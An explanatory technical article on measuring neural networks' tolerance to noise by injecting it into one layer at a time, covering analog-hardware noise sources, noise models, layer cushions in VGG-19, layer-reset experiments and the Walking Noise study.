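# Testing a neural network's robustness by adding noise to one layer at a time

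## Noise, layers and what a single accuracy figure leaves out

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a series of simple steps called layers. Most layers multiply their inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and add up the products. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs more accurate. Other layers have no weights and apply a fixed operation, such as pooling, which commonly replaces a small patch of values with the largest of them. Some studies count only the steps with weights as layers and others count every step, so layer numbers from different papers do not always match. The numbers a layer passes to the next one are called its activations.

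Robustness to noise is a network's ability to keep giving the right output while random errors disturb its arithmetic. Researchers usually measure it by adding noise to the whole network at once and reporting the accuracy that remains. A more detailed test adds noise to only one layer at a time and records the damage. The resulting list of scores, one for each layer, is the network's layer profile. A profile takes more testing, since a network of fifty layers needs fifty rounds.

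### Where the noise comes from

Much of the interest comes from analog hardware. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) point out in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that moving weights between memory and processor can take more time and energy than the arithmetic itself. Analog in-memory computing leaves the weights in memory, where each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage representing an activation drives a current through the cell equal to the voltage times the conductance. The currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire, which gives the weighted sum that the layer needs. System studies that Karfakis and Gupta cite project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100 graphics processor for models that fit into the memory arrays.

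The current only approximates the intended sum. The input converter can produce only a limited number of voltages, so it rounds each activation. Writing a weight into a cell leaves the conductance slightly off target (programming noise), each reading of the cell differs slightly (read noise), and the conductance drifts over time. A second converter at the end of the column rounds the result and cuts off values beyond its range. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) identifies programming noise and the two converters as the dominant sources of error. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (2026) describes the underlying device physics, including thermal noise from the agitation of charge carriers, shot noise from carriers crossing energy barriers one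 at a time, and the randomness with which conductive filaments form inside some memory devices. Averaging several runs reduces read noise because it varies from run to run, but a programming error remains until someone rewrites the cell.

The combined damage can be severe. Karfakis and Gupta simulated the state of one type of memory one day after programming, with 6-bit output converters. The image classifier ViT-B/16 fell from 84.5% accuracy to 37.4%, and the language model Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on a set of benchmarks.

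Digital hardware also introduces errors. A failing memory cell or a stray particle can flip one bit of a stored number, changing the number slightly or by many orders of magnitude, depending on the bit. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantization, introduces rounding error. Many researchers model this error as noise, although it is not strictly random, because the same weight always rounds the same way. *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network* (Zhou, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) calculates that each bit removed multiplies the expected squared error by four.

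Noise can also be present in the input, before the first layer. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied language models that receive damaged text and found that dropping or replacing parts of the input generally did more harm than adding distracting material.

### Two kinds of noise and two ways of injecting it

Simulations usually reduce this mixture to two formulas. Let x be an activation, y its noisy version, σ the strength of the noise, and ε a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

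Additive noise: y = x + σε

Multiplicative noise: y = x · (1 + σε)

With σ = 0.5, additive noise shifts activations of 0.1 and 10 by about 0.5 each, which swamps the small one and hardly changes the large one. Multiplicative noise shifts them by about 0.05 and 5, half their size in each case. So larger activations give some protection against additive noise but none against multiplicative noise. A tolerance of σ = 0.5 for additive noise therefore means little without some idea of how large the activations are.

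Additive and multiplicative noise both occur in real circuits. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (Semenova, Larger and Brunner, 2021) gives the example of a resistor, whose thermal noise adds to the signal. If the same resistor sets the gain of an amplifier, its fluctuations multiply the signal instead.

In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) trained a classifier for handwritten digits with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 20 neurons, then disturbed the outputs of those neurons with additive or multiplicative noise. Accuracy without noise was about 94%. With additive noise, it held until σ reached about 0.14 and fell to 31.6% at σ = 1.4. With multiplicative noise, it began to fall only around σ = 0.45 and was still 47.8% at σ = 1.4. The activations in this network lie between 0 and 1, so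 multiplicative noise of a given σ always disturbs them less than additive noise does. Additive noise may not be the more harmful kind in networks with large activations.

An experimenter also has to choose where to add the noise. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) list three possible points in a matrix multiplication: when the weights are read, during the multiplying and adding, and when the results are passed on. They chose the last because noise on the activations can represent the noise accumulated at the other two. Global injection adds noise of the same strength to every layer at once, while single-layer injection adds it to one layer and leaves the rest of the network clean.

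Finally, a test can add noise only when the network is in use, or during training as well. The first case corresponds to running an unmodified network on a noisy chip. The second, called noisy training, lets the weights adapt to the noise. It is one form of hardening, which is any change to training, hardware or execution that makes a network tolerate more noise.

### The accuracy–noise curve

Measure a network's accuracy on test data, raise σ a little, measure again, and carry on until the output is worthless. The plot of accuracy against σ typically has a flat stretch at the start, a fall, and a floor where the network does no better than guessing. With K equally common classes the floor is 1/K, or 10% for ten classes. Borras and colleagues fit a logistic function to the measured points:

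F(σ) = 2δa / (1 + e^((σ−μ)/s)) + a_min, with δa = (a_max − a_min)/2

Here a_max and a_min are the highest and lowest accuracy, s sets how gradual the fall is, and μ is the midpoint noise level. For σ far below μ the exponential is close to zero and F is close to a_max. For σ far above μ it is huge and F approaches a_min. At σ = μ the exponent is zero, the exponential equals 1, and

F(μ) = 2δa/2 + a_min = δa + a_min = (a_max + a_min)/2

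which is the midpoint between the best and the worst accuracy. A ten-class network with 75% clean accuracy reaches its μ at 42.5%. The prose of *Walking Noise* describes μ as the noise at which the network keeps half of its maximum accuracy, which would be 37.5%, but the fitted formula gives the midpoint. A higher μ means a more robust network.

Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, prefer fitting a curve to picking the measured point nearest the midpoint, because the fit uses all the data, is less sensitive to fluctuations between training runs and comes with an error estimate. The fit assumes a curve of roughly this shape, but some networks under multiplicative noise have a different one.

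Global injection gives one μ for the whole network. In the doctoral thesis *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) lists this figure for three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without noisy training, μ for additive noise is 0.154 for VGG-11, 0.286 for LeNet-5 and 0.494 for ResNet-18. These figures help in choosing among the three networks. Klein attributes ResNet-18's lead to its skip connections, which carry activations past some of the layers. The three global figures can't be used to test this explanation, though it may well be right.

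Global figures can also give conflicting results. Borras and colleagues tested whether batch normalization, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread, helps against noise. With noisy training and additive noise on CIFAR-10, it raised the global μ of LeNet-5 from 1.62 to 1.95 but lowered that of a plain three-layer network from 2.89 to 2.11. They called the results inconclusive and turned to injecting noise into one layer at a time. Klein, who took part in that work, later made the general point in his thesis that network-level measures "conceal that sensitivity to perturbations is highly heterogeneous across layers".

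### Same score, different networks

As a simple example, suppose that noise of strength σ in layer i adds a variance of g_i²σ² to the network's output, where g_i depends on how the later layers change the noise, and that accuracy reaches its midpoint when the total variance at the output reaches a fixed value T.

With noise in layer i alone, the midpoint comes at σ = μ_i, so g_i²μ_i² = T, and therefore g_i² = T/μ_i². With noise in all layers the variances add up, and the midpoint comes at σ = μ_global, so μ_global² · Σ g_i² = T. Putting the first result into the second gives

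1/μ_global² = Σ 1/μ_i²

Suppose two networks have five layers each. In network A, every layer has μ_i = 2.24, so each term is 0.2 and the sum is 1. In network B, one layer has μ_i = 1.05 and contributes 0.907, while the other four each have μ_i = 6.56 and contribute 0.023. The sum is again 1, so global injection gives both networks a score of 1.00.

If an engineer halves the noise σ in one layer, that layer's term falls to a quarter of its value. In A, the sum then falls from 1 to 0.85, and μ_global rises to 1.08. In B, halving the noise in the fragile layer reduces the sum to 0.32 and raises μ_global to 1.77, but halving it in any other layer barely changes either value.

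| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer midpoints μ_i | 2.24 in all five layers | 1.05 in one layer, 6.56 in four |
| μ_global | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| μ_global, noise halved in one layer | 1.08 | 1.77 (fragile layer), 1.01 (any other) |
| μ_global, one layer free of noise | 1.12 | 3.28 (fragile layer), 1.01 (any other) |

So the profile is most useful when the network resembles B, while for A it would show only that no layer is a good place to start.

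This illustration assumes that the noise is small and independent from layer to layer, that the network responds to it linearly, and that nobody retrains the network between measurements. Zhou and colleagues tested these assumptions fairly directly in 2017. They quantized the layers of four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and a ResNet) separately and then all together, and compared the squared errors at the last set of activations. The separate errors added up to the joint error except when the errors were large, and by then accuracy was already close to zero.

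The assumption of a fixed threshold T was less accurate. In AlexNet, to cause the same drop in accuracy, error that started in the last layer had to be almost four times as large at the output, in squared size, as error from any of the first six layers. The formula still holds, because g_i can include such a factor.

Correlated noise is a more serious problem. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019) reports that averaging over neurons reduces independent noise but not noise shared by all the neurons in a layer. Noise shared between layers poses a similar problem. If a drifting supply voltage disturbed all five layers together, and their effects on the output were all in the same direction, the standard deviations would add instead of the variances. A would then score 0.45 and B 0.64, so they would no longer be tied.

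Linearity can also fail. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) quantized the memory of a small language model both one layer at a time and in all layers at once, and the damage from the single layers summed to only about half the damage from quantizing them all. Retraining with noise changes the weights, and therefore every g_i. If each μ_i comes from a network trained with noise in that layer, the five scores belong to five different networks, and the sum does not describe any of them.

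### Fragility, damping and compensation

In the passage about network-level measures, Klein suggests that early layers may amplify noise, middle layers can compensate through redundancy, and late layers often remain fragile. A layer profile is direct evidence only for the claim about fragility.

A layer is fragile if adding a little noise to it spoils the output. In the model above, a fragile layer has a low μ_i and a high g_i. The cause may be in the layer itself, for example if its activations are small compared with the added noise. It may also be in later layers that amplify the noise reaching them.

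A layer dampens noise from earlier layers if that noise is weaker, relative to the signal, at the layer's output than at its input. For example, a layer that rounds every value to 0 or 1 removes small errors from earlier layers. But noise added to the layer's own output comes after the rounding, so the layer cannot remove it. A layer can therefore dampen incoming noise well and still be fragile when noise is added to its output. Showing that a layer dampens noise requires comparing the noise before and after the layer.

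Much of the damping in simple networks comes from the activation function, the fixed curve through which each neuron passes its weighted sum. Semenova and colleagues showed that, in networks with uniform connections, each layer multiplies small noise variance by roughly the square of the curve's slope. A slope of one half leaves a quarter of the variance, and noise stops accumulating with depth as long as the slope stays at or below one. Trained weights, however, can amplify noise. Maksimov and colleagues injected noise into each of three hidden layers of 20 neurons separately and found that the first was the most fragile. They attribute this to the weights that follow, which multiply the noise variance by 13.3 between the first and second hidden layers and by 17.0 between the second and third.

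That explanation looks incomplete. The activation function in these networks has a slope of at most one quarter, so it cuts the variance of small noise to a sixteenth or less at each step. Together the two steps multiply the variance by at most about 0.9, which means amplification and damping nearly cancel. Something else probably contributes to the first layer's fragility. Perhaps the noise has become correlated across neurons by the time it reaches the third layer. The experiment does show the damping quite clearly. The same noise did much less harm when it entered before the activation function than after it, and for additive noise the ranking of the layers also changed, so a layer's score depends on exactly where the noise is injected.

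Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*. Quantizing weights to 3 bits cut the average accuracy score of Llama-3.1-8B from 73.7 to 59.2, while the score of the 70-billion-parameter version fell only from 79.0 to 77.0. To find out why size helps, they measured the error that quantization newly introduces in each part of a model, then tracked whether errors shrank, persisted or grew from layer to layer. In larger models, the new errors were smaller and the later layers amplified them less, two effects that accuracy alone could not have separated.

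Compensation is the hardest of these claims to establish. It means that other parts of the network make up for the harm rather than filter out the disturbance, for instance by supplying the same information along another route. A high μ_i is weak evidence of compensation, since the layer may have contributed little in the first place.

The best-studied case comes from experiments that delete parts of language models. Other parts then often shift so that the behaviour partly survives, an effect that researchers call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked whether those other parts switch on in response to the damage. They took one or two neurons that carry much of a model's true-or-false judgement and, instead of deleting them, turned their signal down by degrees. The dose λ ran from 1 (untouched) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (signal reversed). At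 each dose they measured how much a later component r contributed to the judgement, and in this range the contribution followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope γ_r reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the signal even in the undamaged model. When damage weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too, which makes the component look as if it were responding to the damage. A component that switched on only after damage would have given a flat line with a bend in it. The weaker opposition does reduce the harm, so the component compensates, but through a fixed effect that doesn't depend on damage. Against random noise, such an effect would presumably cancel part of each fluctuation and the same share of the signal.

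Compensation also limits what single-layer injection can show. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes that, in a model with self-repair, how important a component is depends on which other components are still intact. Single-layer injection tests each layer with all the others intact. A layer may score high because another layer compensates for its noise, but on a chip where every layer is noisy, the compensating layer is noisy too.

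## Two early experiments: noise that fades in VGG-19 and layers that can be reset

Two early experiments that examined trained networks one layer at a time came out of a puzzle in learning theory, rather than work on noisy hardware. Deep networks usually have more weights than training examples, so they could memorise the examples, yet they do well on new data.

### Following noise through VGG-19

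*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) uses compression to bound a network's error on new data. If a network with far fewer adjustable numbers gives almost the same outputs as the trained one, the smaller network has little room to memorise, which limits its error on new data. Compressing a layer slightly changes its output, so how far a network can be compressed depends on how much the later layers amplify or shrink that change. Earlier proofs assumed the worst case, in which every layer amplifies the change by the largest factor its weights allow. For the network in this experiment, the lowest of the earlier bounds was about 10¹⁵, too large to be useful.

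To see what actually happens to an error, they trained VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10. It classified all the training images and 92.45% of the validation images correctly. They then added Gaussian noise (random values from a normal distribution) to the input of one layer. They scaled the noise so that its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, was 10% of the norm of the clean input. At each later layer i they compared the noisy activations x̂ᵢ with the clean ones xᵢ:

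relative error at layer i = ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖

Repeating this for different starting layers gave a set of curves in which the relative error fell rapidly as the noise travelled to higher layers. Earlier papers had checked only whether the network's final output was stable.

The noise is additive, but its total size scales with that of the signal, so a layer with small activations is at no disadvantage. The curves therefore compare the noise before and after it passes through the later layers, as a claim about damping requires. They don't use labels or measure accuracy.

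### Why a layer can shrink random noise

Arora and colleagues trace the fading to a quantity they call the layer cushion. A layer receives a list x of d activations and multiplies it by its weight matrix A. Let ‖A‖_F be the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. The layer cushion is the largest number c for which

‖Ax‖ ≥ c · ‖A‖_F · ‖x‖

holds for every image in the training set. It lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that the layer's outputs are large considering the size of its weights and inputs.

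Now add noise η to the input, consisting of d independent random values with mean 0 and variance s². The expected energy of the noise (its squared norm) is ds², so relative to the signal it is

R_in = ds² / ‖x‖²

The layer turns x + η into Ax + Aη. Each output contains a weighted sum of the noise values, whose variance is s² times the sum of that output's squared weights. Over all outputs this adds up to s²‖A‖_F². The relative noise energy after the layer is therefore

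R_out = s²‖A‖_F² / ‖Ax‖²

By the definition of the cushion, ‖Ax‖² is at least c²‖A‖_F²‖x‖². Putting this in gives

R_out ≤ s² / (c²‖x‖²) = R_in / (c²d)

So the layer multiplies the relative noise energy by at most 1/(c²d), and always shrinks it if c is larger than 1/√d.

For example, suppose a layer multiplies the first of its two inputs by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so that ‖A‖_F² = 10. The energy of noise spread evenly over both inputs grows fivefold. If the signal lies entirely in the first input, its energy grows ninefold, so the relative noise energy falls to 5/9 of its original value. If the signal lies entirely in the second input, its energy stays the same, so the relative noise energy rises fivefold. Because random noise is spread over all directions, the same weights and noise can give either result, depending on whether the signal lies in a direction that the weights stretch.

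The effect can be large in a wide layer. With 512 inputs and a cushion of 0.1, the factor is about 0.2, which would cut a relative error of 10% to about 4.4%.

The derivation covers a single matrix, but VGG-19 applies the ReLU function between its matrices, which replaces negative values with zero. As long as the noise does not push any value across zero, several layers in a row still act on it like one matrix, and Arora and colleagues define an "interlayer cushion" for them in the same way. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019) points out that the fading argument depends on the assumption that no value crosses zero. In practice, some values do cross zero, which switches neurons on or off. Arora and colleagues use a separate condition to limit the resulting deviation, and they checked this condition on VGG-19.

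The argument also applies only to random noise. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) measured the cushion in several versions of ResNet-18 and offers it as a partial explanation of why the network weakens adversarial noise, meaning small changes to an image that an attacker chooses to cause a mistake. This explanation seems doubtful because an attacker can pick exactly the directions that the weights amplify, while the formula averages over all directions.

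### What training does to the cushion

A matrix of random weights stretches all directions about equally, so its cushion is close to 1/√d, the factor 1/(c²d) is close to 1, and relative noise passes through roughly unchanged. Arora and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of VGG-19 and found that training raised the cushion drastically, especially from layer 8 upward, where most of the weights are.

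They also trained two copies of AlexNet, one on CIFAR-10 and one on the same images with the labels shuffled at random. Both classified every training image correctly, but on validation images the first reached 77.22% accuracy and the second 9.86%, no better than guessing. The first network also had larger cushions. So fitting the training set perfectly is not enough to produce the damping. Perhaps memorising arbitrary labels forces a network to keep many directions apart, whereas real categories let it concentrate on a few. This is a guess, since they compared only one network of each kind.

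From the cushions and the other measured properties, the proof gives an effective number of weights for each layer:

| Layer of VGG-19 | Actual weights | Effective weights | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
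| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they are useful mainly for comparing layers. A share above 100% means the method finds no reduction in that layer's weights. The drop between layers 6 and 9 comes roughly where training began to raise the cushion most. Layers 4 and 6 make up 98% of the effective weights in the table, which a single total would not show. Arora and colleagues used this profile to prove a better bound and did not try to make the network more tolerant of noise.

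Noise does not fade in every network. In the digit classifiers of Maksimov and colleagues, the first hidden layer was the most fragile, even in networks with only two hidden layers. Width may be part of the reason. Because c cannot exceed 1, a layer with d inputs can at best reduce relative noise energy to 1/d of what arrives, which is 1/20 for 20 inputs and 1/512 for 512. The experiments also used different activation functions and noise scales, so width probably does not explain the whole difference.

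Transformers, the networks behind current language models, seem to fall in between. *Echo* (2026) cites evidence that small disturbances in trained transformers grow with depth at the same rate as the activations, so the relative error would stay about the same from layer to layer.

### Resetting one layer at a time

The second experiment, from Zhang, Bengio and Singer's *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019, final version 2022), starts with a fully trained network and replaces the weights of one layer. The new weights are either the values that layer had before training (re-initialization) or fresh random values (re-randomization). All other layers keep their trained weights, and the network is tested again without retraining.

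The networks included fully connected ones for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and VGG networks and ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. The larger networks classified images from CIFAR-10 or from ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. In most runs the researchers left out batch normalization and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), because each has its own effect on the weights during training.

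The layers fell into two groups. Resetting a "critical" layer cut accuracy almost to the level of guessing, from 89% to around 10% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Resetting an "ambient" layer hardly changed accuracy. The paper's final version calls ambient layers "robust", but the older term avoids confusion with robustness to noise.

In sufficiently wide fully connected networks on MNIST, resetting any layer above the first to its initial weights did little harm. In VGG-16, the upper layers were ambient. ResNets are divided into stages of several blocks, and their ambient layers were mostly in the blocks after the first in each stage. The pattern remained when the researchers added batch normalization and weight decay. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reports that the split also appears in transformers, including ones for images and text.

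Ambient layers cannot all be reset at once. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, resetting everything above the first layer together ruined the accuracy, although the network had tolerated resetting each of those layers alone. Resetting every other layer worked much better, so about half the layers could go back to their initial weights together. Self-repair similarly limits what injecting noise into a single layer can show.

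Zhang and colleagues report that ambient layers are often, but not always, the ones that training barely changed. On MNIST they found no clear relation between how far a layer's weights had moved and how well the network performed after that layer was reset. In VGG-16, the upper layers had moved little on average, but some individual weights in them had moved a long way. With batch normalization and weight decay, resetting some ResNet-50 layers to their initial weights did less harm than resetting them to their weights after the first pass through the data. This may be because, on CIFAR-10, the weights were further from their initial values after that first pass than at the end of training. On ImageNet this relation was no longer clear.

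Which layers are critical can also depend on the network and the task. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reset single layers to their weights from earlier in training and measured accuracy on mislabeled training examples, which a network can only memorize. The critical layers for these examples were at different depths in different architectures, and they resembled the critical layers for correctly labeled examples.

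Zhang and colleagues tried to use the ambient layers as a defence, hoping that a network that keeps changing would be harder to attack. They took a trained ResNet with four stages of four blocks and stored four sets of random weights for each block. For every prediction, they picked some stages at random and replaced the weights of one block in each with one of its stored random sets. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

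| Blocks swapped | Clean images | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 89.6 | 62.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 89.1 | 67.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 88.2 | 69.1 | 5.6 |

Discarding the training of four of the sixteen blocks lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. The gain against the weak attack is impressive, but there is almost none against the strong one, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an attack designed for randomised networks might break the defence completely. The defence also protects against deliberately chosen changes to the image, and the experiment gives no reason to expect more tolerance of noise inside the network.

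### Why the two measurements can disagree

A reset can be a much larger change than a small amount of noise. Replacing a layer's trained weights with fresh, unrelated random weights of the same norm produces a change about 1.4 times that norm, whereas Arora and colleagues disturbed a layer's input by 10%. Returning a layer to its own initial weights can be a much smaller change, depending on how far training moved the layer, and a layer that never moved passes this test automatically.

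Noise in the activations also varies from one run to the next, while a reset layer applies the same wrong weights to every image. Resetting a layer therefore tests whether the network needs what that layer learned, not whether the layer still works with imprecise arithmetic.

A layer can damp noise well and still be critical. It damps noise because its trained weights stretch the directions in which the signal lies. Random weights stretch all directions about equally, so a reset destroys both the damping and any features the later layers relied on.

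The opposite case is a layer that stays close to its random initial weights. It can be ambient because the later layers still work with its random mixture of the inputs. But its cushion is about 1/√d, so it passes on noise at its input without reducing it.

In VGG-19, the cushion rose most in the upper layers. In VGG-16, the upper layers were the ones that could be reset, and their weights had also changed relatively little in training. It is unclear how a small change to the weights can improve the damping so much, or why undoing it does so little harm.

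A random matrix with 512 inputs and ‖A‖_F = 1 passes on about 1/512 of the signal's energy, or 0.002. Adding a change of norm 0.1 that acts only on the direction of the signal contributes another 0.01, so c² rises to about 0.012. The factor 1/(c²d) then falls from 1 to about 0.16, which reduces the relative noise energy by about five sixths.

A reset network runs without added noise, so losing the damping may barely affect its accuracy. If so, a VGG network with a reset upper layer would keep its accuracy on clean activations but lose some of its tolerance to noise. The two experiments can't confirm this because they used different versions of VGG and different training settings. Confirming it would require injecting noise into a network after resetting one of its layers.

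Noise can also cause a large relative error without changing accuracy, for example by raising the scores of all the classes equally, which leaves the predicted label unchanged. Even a small error can change the label if the scores for "cat" and "dog" are close. Noise added near the end of the network passes through few layers that could damp it. If every layer damped noise as in VGG-19, a profile based on the error at the output would therefore tend to show the last layers as the most fragile, even if they damped noise just as well as the others.

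Neither property is easy to determine from the weights. The cushion depends on the direction of the signal, so computing it requires real inputs. For resets, *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* found that measures calculated from the weights alone could not reliably distinguish critical layers from ambient ones. It tested many small networks trained on MNIST, then pretrained image models and GPT-2.

### From injected noise to corrupted images

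*The Shape of Noise*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also follows a disturbance through a network, but starts by corrupting the image itself. Researchers often test image classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with corruptions such as blur and visual noise. They usually summarise the results as the mean corruption error, which averages the mistakes over the types of corruption. This average does not show where in the network the damage grows or shrinks.

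The paper's Perturbation Evaluation Framework breaks a model's response to corrupted images down by layer. The paper reports that patterns of amplification and suppression differ between architectures. The experiments also include injecting disturbances directly into intermediate layers. They go further than Arora and colleagues did by using the layer profiles to decide where to stabilise a model. The paper concludes cautiously that layer-by-layer diagnosis complements aggregate benchmarks and helps in "targeting robustness behavior". Researchers have since traced disturbances through language models in a similar way, using divergence profiles that compare a damaged run with a clean one at each layer.

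## Additive noise in one layer at a time: the Walking Noise experiments

The curves for VGG-19 show how much an error shrinks as it passes through the network. Borras and colleagues instead measured how much noise every layer of several small classifiers can take before the predictions go wrong. They called the method Walking Noise because the place where they add the noise moves through the network one layer at a time.

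### The procedure

A layer profile with noisy training takes these steps:

1. Put a noise module after every layer, including layers without weights. An active module adds noise of strength σ to the layer's activations.
2. Activate the module after one layer and leave all the others off.
3. Choose σ and train the network with that module running. Average the accuracy over the last five passes through the training data.
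4. Do this three times for each σ, to see how much the result varies between training runs.
5. Raise σ and train again, until the network does no better than guessing.
6. Fit the logistic curve to the results and read off μ.
7. Move on to the next layer.

The fit takes the variation between runs into account. If a_k is the average accuracy at noise level σ_k and Δa_k is its uncertainty, the fit looks for the curve F that minimises

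Σ [(F(σ_k) − a_k) / Δa_k]²

A point with twice the uncertainty therefore counts a quarter as much. This weighting matters because training runs differ most in the middle of the curve, where accuracy is falling and where μ lies.

The modules act only in the forward pass, which computes the output, and not in the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. For additive noise, the gradient is still exact, because the noisy activation is y = x + σε and a small change in x changes y by the same amount, whatever the noise. The weights still adapt to the noise, because training reduces errors computed from noisy outputs.

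Adding noise only at inference, when the trained network is used, takes much less computation than training with noise. The experimenter trains the network once without noise, then activates one noise module at a time and measures the accuracy. With noisy training, every point on every curve requires its own training runs. A network with 11 layers, tested at 20 noise levels with three runs each, would require 660 training runs. These runs are independent, so they can all be done in parallel.

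Borras and colleagues reported more than 200,000 experiments in the first version of the work, from 2022, and more than 490,000 in the final version, which they published in 2024 at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD.

The experiments used three kinds of network, each with and without batch normalization. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) has three fully connected layers with 64 neurons. LeNet-5, an image classifier from 1998, has two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Convolutional layers slide a small set of weights across the image. CNN-S is a small convolutional network for speech. The five datasets are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, and Google Speech Commands (short spoken words).

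### Noise in every layer at once

Before testing single layers, Borras and colleagues injected noise throughout the network, except after batch normalization layers, so that networks with and without batch normalization received the same amount. The table gives μ for additive noise. The values for noisy training come from the 2022 version of the paper, and those for noise added only at inference come from the appendix of the final version.

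| Dataset and network | Noisy training, without batch norm. | Noisy training, with batch norm. | Inference only, without batch norm. | Inference only, with batch norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.69 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1.34 | 1.61 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 2.89 | 2.11 | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 1.62 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Speech, MLP | 5.83 | 2.06 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
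| Speech, CNN-S | 7.89 | 3.73 | 1.85 | 0.24 |

Noisy training helped every network, raising μ by a factor of 1.8 to 15.5. Under noisy training, batch normalization helped LeNet-5 on both image datasets but hurt the other two networks. Because of this mixed result, Borras and colleagues turned to single layers.

### The profile of LeNet-5

Walking Noise started with two expectations for the single-layer tests. A network that trains under constant noise should learn larger weights, because these make the signal larger while the noise stays the same. Inner layers should also tolerate more noise than the first and last ones. The second expectation came from quantization, where engineers have found that rounding the input and output layers too coarsely greatly reduces accuracy.

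LeNet-5 with batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10, matched both. When noise was added only at inference, every layer was fairly fragile. Training with noise raised μ considerably, most of all in the five layers with weights. Of those five, the three inner layers tolerated more noise than the first and last. The layers without weights, such as pooling, had lower μ, and it was about the same in nearly all of them. The other networks and datasets showed similar patterns across layers.

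Without batch normalization, noisy training still helped, but the regular pattern disappeared. Almost every layer had a slightly lower μ than the same layer in the normalized network. Tolerance rose from the input towards the inner layers and then fell towards the output, except that the last two layers tolerated exceptionally large amounts of noise.

Borras and colleagues offer two reasons for this exception. First, the network's output has only ten values, one for each class, so the module there adds less noise in total. Second, layer 9, just before the last two, has 84 × 120 weights. With so many weights, it can produce large activations even if each weight is small, and without batch normalization nothing scales them back down.

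The argument about the number of values is doubtful. A layer with fewer values receives less noise in total, but it also carries less signal. The argument also applies only to the last layer, since the one before it passes on 84 values. And in the digit classifiers of Maksimov and colleagues, wider layers tolerated more noise. A network with hidden layers of 350, 250 and 200 neurons was more robust than networks with 10 or 30 neurons in each of three hidden layers. Their explanation is that the next layer averages over many independent errors.

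Large activations are a better explanation, because they can put the highest class score far above the next. If the top two scores are 20 apart and σ is 3, the noise on their difference has a standard deviation of about 4.2 and almost never reverses their order. If the scores are only 2 apart, the same noise reverses their order in nearly a third of cases.

### How larger weights protect a layer

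In the normalized networks, batch normalization comes directly after each layer with weights except the last, and the noise enters between the two. Suppose the layer's clean output has a standard deviation of s. The noise raises the variance from s² to s² + σ², and batch normalization then rescales the sum to a variance of 1. The share of that variance that comes from the signal is

s² / (s² + σ²)

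With s = 1 and σ = 5, the signal's share is 1/26, or about 4%. Multiplying all the layer's weights by 10 makes s = 10 and raises the share to 100/125, or 80%. The later layers still receive activations of the same overall size, but these now consist mostly of signal.

Without noise, the tenfold increase would have had no effect. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced the technique in *Batch Normalization* (2015), point out that for any positive number a,

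BN((aW)u) = BN(Wu)

where W stands for the layer's weights, u for its input and BN for batch normalization. So the weights can grow without disturbing anything further on. Noise added before the normalization breaks this equality, because the factor a multiplies the signal and leaves the noise alone. Training then has a reason to make a large.

This also explains most of the plateau. A pooling layer comes after the normalization, so its activations have roughly the same spread however large the earlier weights are, and larger weights can't lift them above the noise. This explanation is incomplete, because batch normalization ends by multiplying each activation by a trained factor γ, and a larger γ would also protect the pooling layer from the noise. The plateau suggests that γ grew little, but it's unclear from the experiments why.

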